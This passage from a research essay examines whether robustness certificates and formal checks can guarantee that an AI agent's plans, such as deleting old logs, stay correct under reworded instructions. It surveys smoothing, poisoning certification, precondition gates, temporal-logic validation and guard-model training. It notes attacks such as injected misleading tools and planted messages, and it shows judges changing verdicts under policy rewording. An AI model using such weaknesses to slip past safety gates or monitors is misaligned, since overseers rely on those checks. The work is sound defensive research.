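The learned directions fall short of an aligned measure. On sentences held out of training, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, and even where the average is above 1, many individual reversals may move the representation less than a paraphrase does. The comparison may also make plain distance look worse than it is. Ahtesham and Zhong used the representation at the last token, and one of their eight kinds of rewording turned the sentence into a question, which could by itself move that representation a long way.

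Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how the representations of different parts of a multiple-choice prompt vary together at each layer. Ordinary rewrites that preserved the meaning sometimes changed this pattern more than rewrites that altered the meaning. In a stricter test that kept the number of tokens the same, changing "left of" to "right of" in "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" had a larger effect in the late layers than renaming the two people. This test had only 30 pairs for one model and 20 for another. Part of the effect also comes from the measure itself, which compares the correct answer with the wrong one. Changing the relation changes which answer is correct, so the measure would change even if the model's internal state stayed the same.

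The two studies can be reconciled. In both, plain distance mostly reflects wording when the amount of rewording varies freely, as it did in Frias's typical cases. Meaning is easier to detect when researchers match the size of the edits or train a measure to look for it. A better distance for instructions therefore seems possible, but it would need to be trained on examples of what counts as the same task and tested on kinds of edits it hasn't seen.

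### The same words on different days

Even a perfect understanding of language would not be enough to build an aligned distance between instructions, because the task can depend on more than the text. Take A again, along with two new instructions:

- "Delete the log files from before November"
- "Delete the log files from before October"

On December 1, logs older than 30 days are those from before November, so the first instruction sets the same task as A and the second doesn't. On October 31 of that year, they are those from before October, so the second matches A, while the first would delete every log on the server. An aligned distance must therefore place the first instruction closer to A on December 1 and the second closer on October 31, which a distance that depends only on the words can't do, because the words are the same on both dates.

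## Why a stable label is not a stable plan

Suppose we have a complete list of the instructions that ask for the same thing as A ("Delete the log files older than 30 days"), and a certificate proving that a classifier labels every one of them "delete old logs". This doesn't guarantee that an agent's plans for them will all have the same effect. The argument for this has five premises. Each faces a serious objection, and some of the objections succeed in special cases.

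### Premise 1: A plan is not a label from a fixed list

Smoothing needs many altered copies of A to receive the same label. If a model writes a plan for each copy instead, few of the plans may match word for word. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different plans of just 20 tokens. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that treating each text as its own label makes smoothing "essentially useless".

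One proposed solution is to vote on meanings. The system groups answers with the same meaning, much as semantic entropy does, but a second language model, the judge, decides which answers match. The system then returns the first answer in the largest group.

The guarantee then depends on the judge. Suppose there are only two possible meanings, a share p of the answers has the first one, and the judge is wrong with probability ε. The share that the judge reports is q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so

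p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the judge errs 10% of the time and reports 82%, the true share is 90%. Seferis and colleagues also prove that even when the error rate ε is unknown, the reported share q is a safe lower limit for the true share p, as long as ε is below one half and q is above one half.

Both results assume that the judge makes the two kinds of mistake equally often, which is doubtful for plans. Suppose 40% of the plans delete the old logs and 60% delete the recent ones. The judge accepts every correct plan, but also 40% of the reversed plans, because the commands differ by one character. Although only 24% of its verdicts are wrong, the measured share for "delete old logs" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, a majority, when the true share is 40%.

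One objection is that certificates don't need labels. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) presents a method that works for any output with a suitable distance measure d. The method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns its center. After a small change to the input, a somewhat larger ball around the old center still contains more than half of the new outputs. The new smallest ball also contains at least half of them, so the two balls overlap and their centers can't be far apart. This guarantees, with high probability, that the smoothed system f satisfies d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε₂ for every x′ within ε₁ of x.

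So certificates can cover more than labels, but they are only as useful as the distance used to compare outputs. Under edit distance, the commands with `+30` and `-30` are one character apart, so even an ε₂ of one edit would allow the reversal. A better distance would be 0 for plans with the same effect and 1 for all others. The method then becomes a vote over groups of equivalent plans, and somebody still has to decide which plans are equivalent.

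An inconsistent judge would also break the proof, which requires the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). If the judge matches a with b and b with c, but not a with c, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0. Kumar and Goldstein allow a weaker version that multiplies the right side by a constant, but no constant helps when the right side is 0.

### Premise 2: The certificate covers the voting system

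A smoothing certificate applies only to the vote, so an agent that sends the instruction to the model once has no guarantee, however large the radius.

Researchers sometimes blur the difference between the original model and the smoothed system. Seferis and colleagues at one point describe their radius as a lower limit on the original model's robustness. But they also explain, correctly, that a small change can alter the original model's output arbitrarily and that only the smoothed system resists it. In one of their variants, the original model writes an answer, while the smoothed system returns only "harmful" or "harmless", which an agent can't execute.

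One option is to run the voting system in the pipeline, which has become more practical. Seferis and colleagues timed their method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads images and text, using four A100 chips. It took 2.8 seconds with 100 noisy copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000, and using 100 copies still gave about 60% of the radius. At those speeds, voting would add about one minute to a 20-step task with 100 copies, or 13 minutes with 1,000. That may be acceptable before deleting files from an important server. However, they added noise only to the image, and they describe finding suitable noise for prompts as an open problem. Deleting words is one candidate, but an eight-word command can lose its meaning after a few deletions.

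Voting on whole plans is also harder when the plans involve actions. Many copies of a model can safely propose a next step, because no step is executed until the vote is over. But if each step in a plan depends on the result of the previous one, every copy would need its own replica of the server to find out what its first step returns.

### Premise 3: Keeping the tokens fixed is both too strict and too weak

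Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify generated text directly. They defend against an attacker who tampers with the training data rather than the instruction, but they also have to decide which changes in the output matter.

The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. Changing one training example can affect only one model, and one changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, an attacker who changes k examples can't replace it. This holds only while the earlier tokens stay the same, so the guarantee for a longer text extends only to the smallest k guaranteed for any of its tokens.

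Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means that no token changes, so a harmless change violates it just as a dangerous one does. *Validity* means that the output can't become one of a defined set of harmful outputs. In advice about cleaning a kitchen, changing the first word from "You" to "To" is harmless, but telling the reader to mix bleach with ammonia instead of with water is dangerous. In a laboratory procedure, even changing "2.3g" to "2.2g" may matter a great deal.

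For a plan, stability is too strict because it rejects harmless rewording. "First list the logs, then delete the old ones" and "List the logs first, then delete the old ones" have different first tokens and the same effect. Stability is also too weak if it covers only part of the plan, as it usually does. The table shows averages for three small language models, each in an ensemble of 20:

| Training examples changed | 1 | 5 | 9 |
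|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens certified as unchanged, ordinary vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Tokens certified as unchanged, run-off vote | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Tokens before a given harmful text becomes possible | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

In the command `find /srv/logs -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`, the plus sign comes after the folder and the file pattern, so it is probably beyond the eighth token. Even the best result in the table would protect only the start of the command, not the sign. The path is just as sensitive, because changing `/srv/logs` to `/srv` would make the command delete old logs from other folders too.

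Voting on longer phrases instead of single tokens doesn't solve this. The more tokens a phrase has, the more the votes spread over slightly different versions of it. When Ghitu and Wicker held votes on five tokens at a time, the later phrases were easier to certify than the first two, but mainly because the models had begun producing boilerplate such as a refusal.

The best objection to this premise is that validity is the right goal and researchers can already certify it. This is true for choosing a tool. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 100 examples each, with 150 tools to choose from. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble call a different tool, and the method can't certify more than 250. Running the ensemble on a single chip raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running the models in parallel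 would remove the delay. The ensemble picked the right tool only 67% of the time, so a certified choice can still be wrong.

But a tool's name is also a label from a fixed list. For free text, a validity certificate excludes particular harmful texts, but many other texts can cause the same harm. An agent can delete the recent logs with `find`, with `rm` and a list of file names, or with a short Python script. A certificate that excludes the first command doesn't cover the other two. A certificate for plans would have to exclude effects, such as the loss of any log newer than 30 days, and the tokens alone don't determine the effects.

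### Premise 4: The same plan does different things in different starting states

Steam, a program for buying and running games, once deleted a user's files because the effect of a command changed while its text stayed the same. Its Linux version had a script for removing and reinstalling Steam, which contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. The variable `STEAMROOT` normally holds the location of Steam's own folder, but it was empty when the script ran, according to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone's User Data* (2024). ShellCheck's *SC2115*, a page from the documentation of a tool that finds errors in such scripts, explains that the line then deletes everything in the system's root directory.

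The state can also change after the agent has looked at it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) defines Bind(a, s) as the thing that action a refers to in state s. If s₁ is the state the agent saw and s₂ is the state when it acts, a failure becomes possible when Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂). For example, an agent may decide to buy a product because its price is below the user's limit. If the price rises above the limit while the model is still thinking, the same click makes a purchase the user didn't allow. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found that the weakness was widespread.

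Agents often rely on information that could change before they act on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 realistic tasks with at least two tool calls, such as handling email or making payments. In 56 of them, a later step assumed that something the agent had read earlier was still true, so a change in between could cause trouble. The count doesn't measure how often that happens.

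So nobody can approve an action from its text alone. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) state this as a proposition in *CAGE*: if an action is safe after one tool result and unsafe after another, a rule that ignores the result must be wrong in one of the two cases. In their computer-generated tests from finance and IT operations, 43–46% of matched pairs were of this kind. The rate depends on how they generated the pairs, so it may be very different in practice.

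If two instructions produce the same plan and both runs start from the same state, the effects will be the same, so a defender of certificates can correctly reply that none of this is about wording. But that reply limits the certificate to one moment. The model's input also contains retrieved notes and tool results, and a certificate for edits to the instruction is computed with these held fixed. A new note changes the input, so a certificate computed for A today may not apply next week.

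Checking the state can also protect a plan. ShellCheck's corrected line uses `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which makes the command fail if the variable is empty. Jiang and colleagues check the web page again just before the agent acts, which shortens the risky interval from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong merge two tool calls into one, which cut the interval from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. These are good safeguards, but they come from the design of the plan and its tools, not from a stable label.

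### Premise 5: Guarantees shrink along a pipeline

Koomullil gives a formula for how much robustness is left when several stages follow one another. Each stage i has a margin mᵢ, which is how far its input can move before its decision might change. It also has a gain gᵢ, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between inputs within that margin. A change in the user's input may therefore grow by the product of all the earlier gains before it reaches stage i, and it must still be smaller than mᵢ when it arrives. The whole pipeline tolerates any change smaller than

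B = minᵢ mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁)

Take three stages with margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, where the first two have gains of 2 and 3:

| Stage | Margin | Product of earlier gains | Limit on the original change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.1 |

The budget B is 0.1, a third of what the first stage would tolerate alone. The third stage sets the limit even though it has the widest margin.

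The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem for two stages. For longer pipelines, the theorem is only "specified", meaning Koomullil has stated it precisely and proved it on paper but hasn't had a computer check the proof. The proof is a short induction, so the formula is probably right. Finding the gains and margins of a real language model is a much bigger problem.

Koomullil also notes an exception. If a stage outputs a decision from a fixed list and that decision doesn't change, the next stage receives exactly the same input as before, so the gain is 0 and later stages no longer reduce the budget. In one seven-stage example, the second stage outputs such a decision, and the budget stays at 0.12, the margin of the first stage.

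This works only if the later stages receive only the gate's output. In a typical agent, retrieval may find the same documents for A as for C ("Remove every log that was last written more than 30 days ago"), but the model then receives those documents together with the instruction, so the difference in wording still reaches it. A designer can prevent this by hiding the words from the later stages, as in the robot system CoBoVLA, but the result then depends entirely on the gate's decision being right. The 0.12 is a distance between embeddings, so a user can't tell from it which rewordings are safe.

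Another problem is that two guarantees can both be true and still fail together. Delattre and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves payments with a low enough risk score. The limit is 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check and 0.52 if it comes from a sanctions check. The agent sees a credit score of 0.46, but the true score may be up to 0.10 higher, and the label for its source may be wrong:

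- If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below 0.60.
- If only the source is wrong, the score is 0.46, which is below 0.52.
- If both are wrong, the score may be 0.56, which is above 0.52.

Separate certificates for the score and the source would both allow the payment. Likewise, if the log-deleting agent had one certificate for edits to the instruction and another for edits to the retrieved notes, neither would cover the case where both change.

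The probability that a plan stays the same also shrinks as the number of steps grows. If each step has a 99% chance of staying the same after a rewording, and the steps are independent, a 20-step plan has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of staying the same. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. For the whole plan to have a 99% chance, each independent step would need about 99.95%. The certificates can also be wrong. If each of 20 certificates has a 95% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 36%. Taking more samples fixes this but requires more computation.

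Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) account for this compounding in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. Their agent chose a tool in each of ten rounds while a program kept adding misleading tools to the collection, and a run succeeded only if all ten choices were acceptable. With Llama 3.1 8B, they showed with 95% confidence that the success rate was at most about 20% when the added tools carried labels such as "[official]". If the rounds were independent and equally hard, a 20% success rate over ten rounds would correspond to about 85% per round.

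Multiplying is too pessimistic if later steps can repair earlier mistakes. An agent that lists the wrong folder may notice and try again, so Yeon and colleagues also report a more lenient measure for tasks that allow a retry. But agents can't be relied on to notice. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information agents received on two benchmarks and found that they often passed it on without recognizing that anything was wrong. Even when runs with altered information succeeded, they could take much more computation. Some mistakes also can't be repaired, such as deleting a log that has no copy.

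A certificate can also cover a whole run. In reinforcement learning, *CROP* (2021) certifies the total reward of a run separately from the individual actions. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise of size σ to what the agent observes and plays the game many times. If 99% of these runs succeed, an attacker who can change the observations by a total of σ can't push the success rate below about 91%, however many steps the game has. This avoids multiplying step-by-step guarantees, but it requires numerical observations, a reward that captures everything that matters, and a task that can run thousands of times without harm. A simulated game meets these conditions, but a task that gives an agent access to a company's only copy of its logs does not.

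### What if the whole output were identical?

The strongest objection avoids most of these premises. Suppose a certificate proved that the deployed agent writes the same plan, character for character, for every instruction in the set. Nobody would need a judge to compare plans, and the guarantee would cover every path and sign. The parser is ordinary code, so it would extract the same tool calls, which would have the same effects from the same starting state.

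This reasoning is sound, and the guarantee is achievable for very short outputs. If an agent's whole plan is always one of five fixed commands, the agent is in effect a classifier, so the existing methods apply to it.

Such a certificate is rarely possible for longer plans. The longest stable beginnings that Ghitu and Wicker certified averaged about eight tokens, while a careful plan to list, copy, check and delete the logs might take hundreds. Their results are for tampered training data and small models, so they don't measure the effect of rewording an instruction. But any method that votes on long texts also splits its votes among many versions of the same content. Requiring a strict format for tool calls would reduce the number of versions. Even then, an agent that plans as it goes will write the same later steps only if its tools keep returning the same results.

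An identical plan is also the wrong goal when the edit changes the meaning. If the set includes B ("newer" instead of "older"), the certificate proves that the agent gets B wrong. Restricting the set to true restatements of A avoids this, but the guarantee then depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a restatement. If the approved list is short, it may be easier to run the agent on every wording in a test environment and compare the results than to prove anything about its text.

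## Guarantees about the plan itself

A program can prove that a plan never deletes a recent log, whatever instruction led to the plan, but not that the user wanted the recent logs kept. Every method for guaranteeing something about plans has a version of this limitation, and the methods differ mainly in who or what has to establish what the user wanted.

### Rules for single actions

Hoare logic, a standard way of proving things about programs, attaches two conditions to each action. If the precondition holds before the action, the postcondition must hold after it. For deleting a log under instruction A ("Delete the log files older than 30 days"), they might be:

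- **Precondition:** the file is in `/srv/logs`, and its last write was more than 30 days ago.
- **Postcondition:** the file is gone, and nothing else has changed.

Koomullil built a gate for agents on this principle. The language model can only propose an action. A small program checks the precondition against the current files, runs the action if the condition holds, and then checks the postcondition. Each step must start from the state where the previous one ended, so the guarantee extends to the whole plan. The proof checker Lean has verified that every step of a certified plan satisfies its declared conditions.

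Koomullil tested the gate on a file-managing agent built on GPT-5, with rules about a file's folder, age and owner and about the number of deletions. The original idea was to trick the agent with planted messages, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the time. The experiment therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly, which tests the gate alone:

| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked | 95% confidence interval |
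|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | |
| Deny-list of forbidden command patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) | 11–50% |
| Gate with preconditions | 12 of 18 (67%) | 44–89% |

None of the six misses broke a declared rule. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other was a move of a recently changed file, in a task whose rules set no age limit for moves. So the 67% mostly reflects how complete the rules were. The gate also let through all six destructive actions that the tasks allowed, but with only six trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

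With the precondition above in force, an agent carrying out A or C ("Remove every log that was last written more than 30 days ago") can't delete a recent log, however badly it misreads the instruction. The gate checks the files just before the agent acts, so it also protects a log that somebody wrote to a minute ago. But it blocks the correct plan for B, which asks for the logs *newer* than 30 days. Somebody has to reverse the rule for B, and if a language model sets the rule by reading the instruction, it can misread the wording and set the wrong rule.

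A standing rule such as "never delete a log less than 30 days old" avoids this but blocks B altogether, which is worthwhile on a server where nobody should be deleting recent logs. The rule has to cover every route to the files, because an agent that can run its own Python script outside the gate can bypass it. Preconditions also don't require the agent to do anything, so an agent that deletes no logs will satisfy the rule.

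### Checking the whole plan against a goal

A checker needs a formal goal to catch a plan that leaves the task undone. Planning software has long used a language called PDDL to specify such goals. One file lists each action's preconditions and effects, and another gives the starting state and the goal. A validator begins at the starting state and goes through the actions in order, checking each one's preconditions and applying its effects. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal.

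If a log can be deleted only when the archive holds a copy, a plan that deletes first and copies second fails at its first step. If the goal is to remove every log last written more than 30 days ago and keep all the others, the validator also rejects the command with `-30` in place of `+30`. This is a proof about the plan's meaning, and it does not depend on how many words differ between two instructions. The proof assumes that the listed effects match what the tools do. If the description of `archive_logs` lists a copy that the tool never makes, the validator will approve a plan that loses the data.

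Some requirements concern the order of events as well as the end state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these with operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). For example, ¬delete U checked means that the agent deletes nothing until it has checked the copies. A program called a model checker can determine whether every possible run of a plan satisfies the formula.

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, use LTL in a much looser way. A language model translates a household task into a formula, and a program checks only that the formula is well formed. The language model then reads the plan a few steps at a time, with terms from the formula as hints, and moves, adds or removes steps. For making tea, their example formula is

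F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

This requires all three actions but doesn't specify their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. The experiments also suggest the logic contributed little. With Claude as the checker, plans averaged 9.47 ordering errors with the LTL step and 9.80 without it, compared with 16.48 without the model's check. The method may improve plans without proving any property of them.

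*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) combines both kinds of check. It turns a robot's map of its surroundings into a simulation and runs the plan there first. Fixed code stops any action whose preconditions fail, such as picking up an object with a full hand. A language model then compares the states before and after the plan and judges whether the result fits the request. This feedback raised the success of three GPT-5 planners by an average of about 39%. The precondition checks are reliable as far as the simulation matches the room, but the second check depends on how the language model interprets the request, such as whether it takes "prep the veggies" to mean slicing both vegetables.

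The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Claude Haiku changed its verdict on an agent's behavior from unsafe to safe when "must not" in the policy was replaced with "is prohibited from".

### From the instruction to the formal goal

A validator can only check a plan against the goal it is given, and somebody has to derive that goal from the instruction. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why no program can fully check this step. A formula for the goal is correct if it allows exactly the outcomes the user intends, and only the user knows what those are.

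Language models still make many mistakes in translation. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into LTL. In one error, the system had to produce an output eventually, but the formula required it immediately.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer models on 1,475 formulas, each with four English descriptions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 68–69% right. The formulas were random and had up to 80 parts, so most instructions to an agent should be easier to translate. The descriptions also caused some of the errors. People reviewed the descriptions that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of the machine-written paraphrases, which raised average accuracy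 by 9 to 11 points.

Natural wording can be harder to translate into PDDL because it leaves out what a reader would take for granted. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), models did better when the description of a block-stacking problem sounded more like PDDL. A person who reads that a block is "on top of a stack" knows that nothing is on that block. Models often left this fact out of the PDDL, which could make the problem unsolvable.

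If A and C mean the same, their formal goals should be equivalent. For PDDL, the algorithm in *Planetarium* (2024) can test this exactly. It turns the objects, starting state and goal of each problem into a graph and checks whether the graphs match. The best evidence on whether paraphrases pass such tests comes from mathematics. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded theorems with fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and had models translate both versions into Lean. Repeating the same prompt gave the same output every time, so the differences between the translations came from the wording.

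They report that the two translations were equivalent for 19–56% of the pairs. These figures don't fit their definition, which counts a pair as inconsistent if either translation fails to compile (if Lean can't read it as a valid statement). For the four OpenAI models, both translations compiled in 7–21% of the pairs, so the share of equivalent pairs can't be higher than that. They may have counted identical outputs as consistent even when neither compiled. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this. Most failures were invalid code, and when both translations compiled, they usually meant the same thing.

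An invalid goal is the better failure for an agent because it stops the plan before it runs. But the experiment included only rewordings, so it couldn't show whether a translator would give B the formal goal of A. This danger is realistic, since Gui and colleagues found that models silently restored the original number in an edited proof. If a translator did the same to an instruction, the validator would prove the plan correct for the wrong goal.

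*FOL-Proof* (2026) introduces an independent check of the model's formula. A fixed grammar derives the possible readings of a sentence, and a program certifies the formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. This should catch a formula that replaces "newer" with "older". But the certificate shows only that a reading is possible, and the user may have meant another. A grammar can't determine, for example, whether a log's age starts at its creation or its last write.

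### Staying on the safe side of an ambiguity

An exact translation isn't always necessary. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, look for a formula that allows nothing the user would forbid, even if it is stricter than the user intended. Their method works like this:

1. A language model proposes several formulas for the same sentence.
2. A logic solver works out which of them imply which others, and arranges them from strict to permissive.
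3. The search starts from strict formulas that guarantee what the sentence demands. At each step toward a more permissive one, a language model judges whether the newly allowed cases still fit the sentence.
4. The search stops where the model says no, and returns the most permissive formulas it reached.

A could mean deleting logs last written more than 30 days ago or logs created more than 30 days ago. The first condition is stricter, so using it is safe under either reading, though it may leave some logs that the user wanted deleted. C states the first condition explicitly. For B, using the creation date is the safe choice, because a log created in the past 30 days was also written in that time.

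Acar and Goldweber prove that the resulting formula is safe if the model never wrongly accepts a step. Wrong refusals only make the formula stricter than necessary. On 20 expert-checked security requirements from Amazon's cloud service, their method always chose a safe formula, while picking the most common formula gave an unsafe one in 25% of cases. Asking the same model one overall question about each formula, without the ordering, also gave an unsafe one in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%.

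This is good evidence that small comparisons are easier to judge than whole formulas. But 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the researchers confirmed 3 unsafe choices among 152 further requirements. There may have been more, because they checked by hand only the cases that another model had flagged. The model's judgments are therefore sometimes unsound, and the proof doesn't apply in those cases.

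### A bound over sampled paraphrases

Statistics can give a guarantee without any formal goal, as long as a program or a person can judge the end state. Take a paraphrase family, which is a declared distribution of rewordings with the same meaning. Draw n wordings independently and run the agent on each from the same starting state in a test environment. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

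p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 runs succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. If 3 of the 300 fail, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval puts the limit at about 2.6%. The agent's randomness also affects each run, so these limits reflect both variation in wording and chance.

The bound does not rule out a rare phrasing that always leads to disaster. If such a phrasing makes up 0.1% of the distribution, it has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 draws. The bound also requires the draws to be independent. Running ten paraphrases 30 times each gives 300 runs, but they provide little information about an eleventh paraphrase.

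Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, derive a version that lets the tester watch the results and stop at any time. After t successes and no failures, the success rate is at least 0.05^(1/t), again with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 99% takes 299 successful runs in a row, and guaranteeing 99.9% takes 2,995. They also prove that when real wordings differ from the sampled ones, the guaranteed rate falls by the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of wordings.

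If 5% of real users write in a slang that the paraphrase generator never produces, r is at least 0.05, and a 99% guarantee falls to 94% or less. The test does not measure r, so someone has to estimate it from real requests. This is probably the weakest part of any such guarantee, because language models tend to write tidier paraphrases than people do.

Published work already certifies language models in this way. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for declaring a distribution of prompts, sampling from it and computing the interval. Most of the paper's results are certificates of failure. For driving scenes with right turns in the rain, it showed with high confidence that the vision model Qwen-VL gives a safe answer at most 10% of the time. Yeon and colleagues likewise certified upper limits on how reliably agents choose tools. For each of five ways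 of distracting the agent, the upper limit was below the lower limit for ordinary collections of tools. It takes far fewer runs to show that a system often fails than to show that it almost never does.

A and C belong in the same family, so a good generator should produce sentences like C. B is outside that family, so the bound doesn't cover excess invariance. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore includes separate tests for paraphrases and for real changes in the evidence. For the log agent, a tester could draw 300 restatements of A and 300 of B. If all 600 runs succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that both failure rates are below about 1.2%.

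That covers one pair of tasks on one server. A different folder or a new set of tools needs another test, unless the original distribution was wide enough to include such variations.

### Rewriting the instruction first

If a program turned both A and C into the same standard sentence, the agent would receive the same input for both, and any remaining difference would come from chance. The robot systems that reworded instructions with rules or swapped in familiar object names used versions of this idea. To guarantee anything, the program has to give all restatements of A one standard form and give B another. It therefore has to recognize which instructions mean the same thing, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

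Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, asked a language model to restore damaged instructions before using them. The damage, chosen to do as much harm as possible, lowered average accuracy on three classification tasks by about 8% when characters were changed and about 17% when words were replaced. Restoring the instructions reduced the accuracy loss by 42%, or by 59% with a model trained for the job and applied repeatedly. Another method, which picked replacement words that made the instruction more predictable, increased the loss by 16%.

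These are useful gains against typos. Agrawal and colleagues left full paraphrases like C to future work, and they didn't test edits that change the task, like B. A rewriter trained to undo word replacements may treat "newer" as damage and change it to "older". The agent would then carry out A, and the word "newer" would not appear anywhere later in the pipeline.

A rewriter can also misinterpret requests that the agent would interpret correctly on its own. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that matches each request to a step in a task and tells the agent whether that step is done, blocked or still to do. With new paraphrases, the gate sometimes marked an unfinished step as done, so the agent skipped it. Without the gate, the agent interpreted the same requests correctly.

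### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also train the model itself to respond to paraphrases in the same way. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with guard models, which decide whether another model's response is safe. For each response, they generated a set of paraphrases, computed one target score for the set, and trained the guard to give every paraphrase a score close to the target. They measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, and also tested accuracy on a separate benchmark:

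| Guard model | Changed verdicts, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |

The rates of changed verdicts look worse than they are because they average three groups of responses (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe) with equal weight. In the confidently safe group, fewer than 1% of verdicts changed even before training.

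Using the average score of each set as the target often gave the fewest changed verdicts, but mostly by pushing scores toward "safe", which Pinneri and Louizos call robust "in a trivial sense", and accuracy fell. Their preferred target leans toward the lower scores when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. With that target, accuracy rose for most models.

Pinneri and Louizos did not use small edits that change the meaning to test for excess invariance. The accuracy benchmark checks for it indirectly, since a guard that gave every input the same verdict would do badly, but the benchmark has no matched pairs like A and B. Their training data is also somewhat concerning because the same small model wrote and filtered the paraphrases. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by the researchers' own threshold. A stricter setting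 raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only 6.5% of the pairs that met the threshold.

One of the researchers' example paraphrases turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence lets authorized people in, so it isn't a restatement. Before training, the guard gave the two sentences safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90. Afterward the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, and both counted as unsafe. The researchers present this as an improvement in stability, but some of the original difference may have been justified. Balanced adversarial training is a better approach for agents because it addresses both the failure to treat paraphrases alike and the failure to tell opposites apart.

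Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that random changes to a prompt often shift a model's internal numbers in a consistent direction. Their method, debiasing, estimates this shift from examples and subtracts it, without retraining the whole model. They also add a certificate based on the margin, which is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random quantity lies more than t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². So if the average margin under random changes is at least √10 (about 3.2) standard deviations above zero, at most 10% of the changes can make the answer wrong.

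The table shows the share of test examples that met a condition of this kind:

| Model | Format changes, before | After | Text changes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Accuracy on unchanged prompts fell by an average of 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the type of change. The text changes were invisible characters, markup and keyboard typos, so the certificate covers neither C nor B. It also allows one random change in ten to produce a wrong answer, and it applies to classification tasks where the first token is the answer. Zhou and colleagues tried debiasing on longer outputs but tested it less extensively. They didn't test for excess invariance either. Even random typos can cause it, because a typo that turns "30" into "20" changes the task,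 so an unchanged answer is wrong.

### Asking when the plans disagree

Before it acts, an agent can check whether the wording of an instruction changes what its plan does. It rewords the instruction several times, makes a plan for each version, runs the plans on a copy of the server and compares the results. If the results differ, it asks the user or does nothing.

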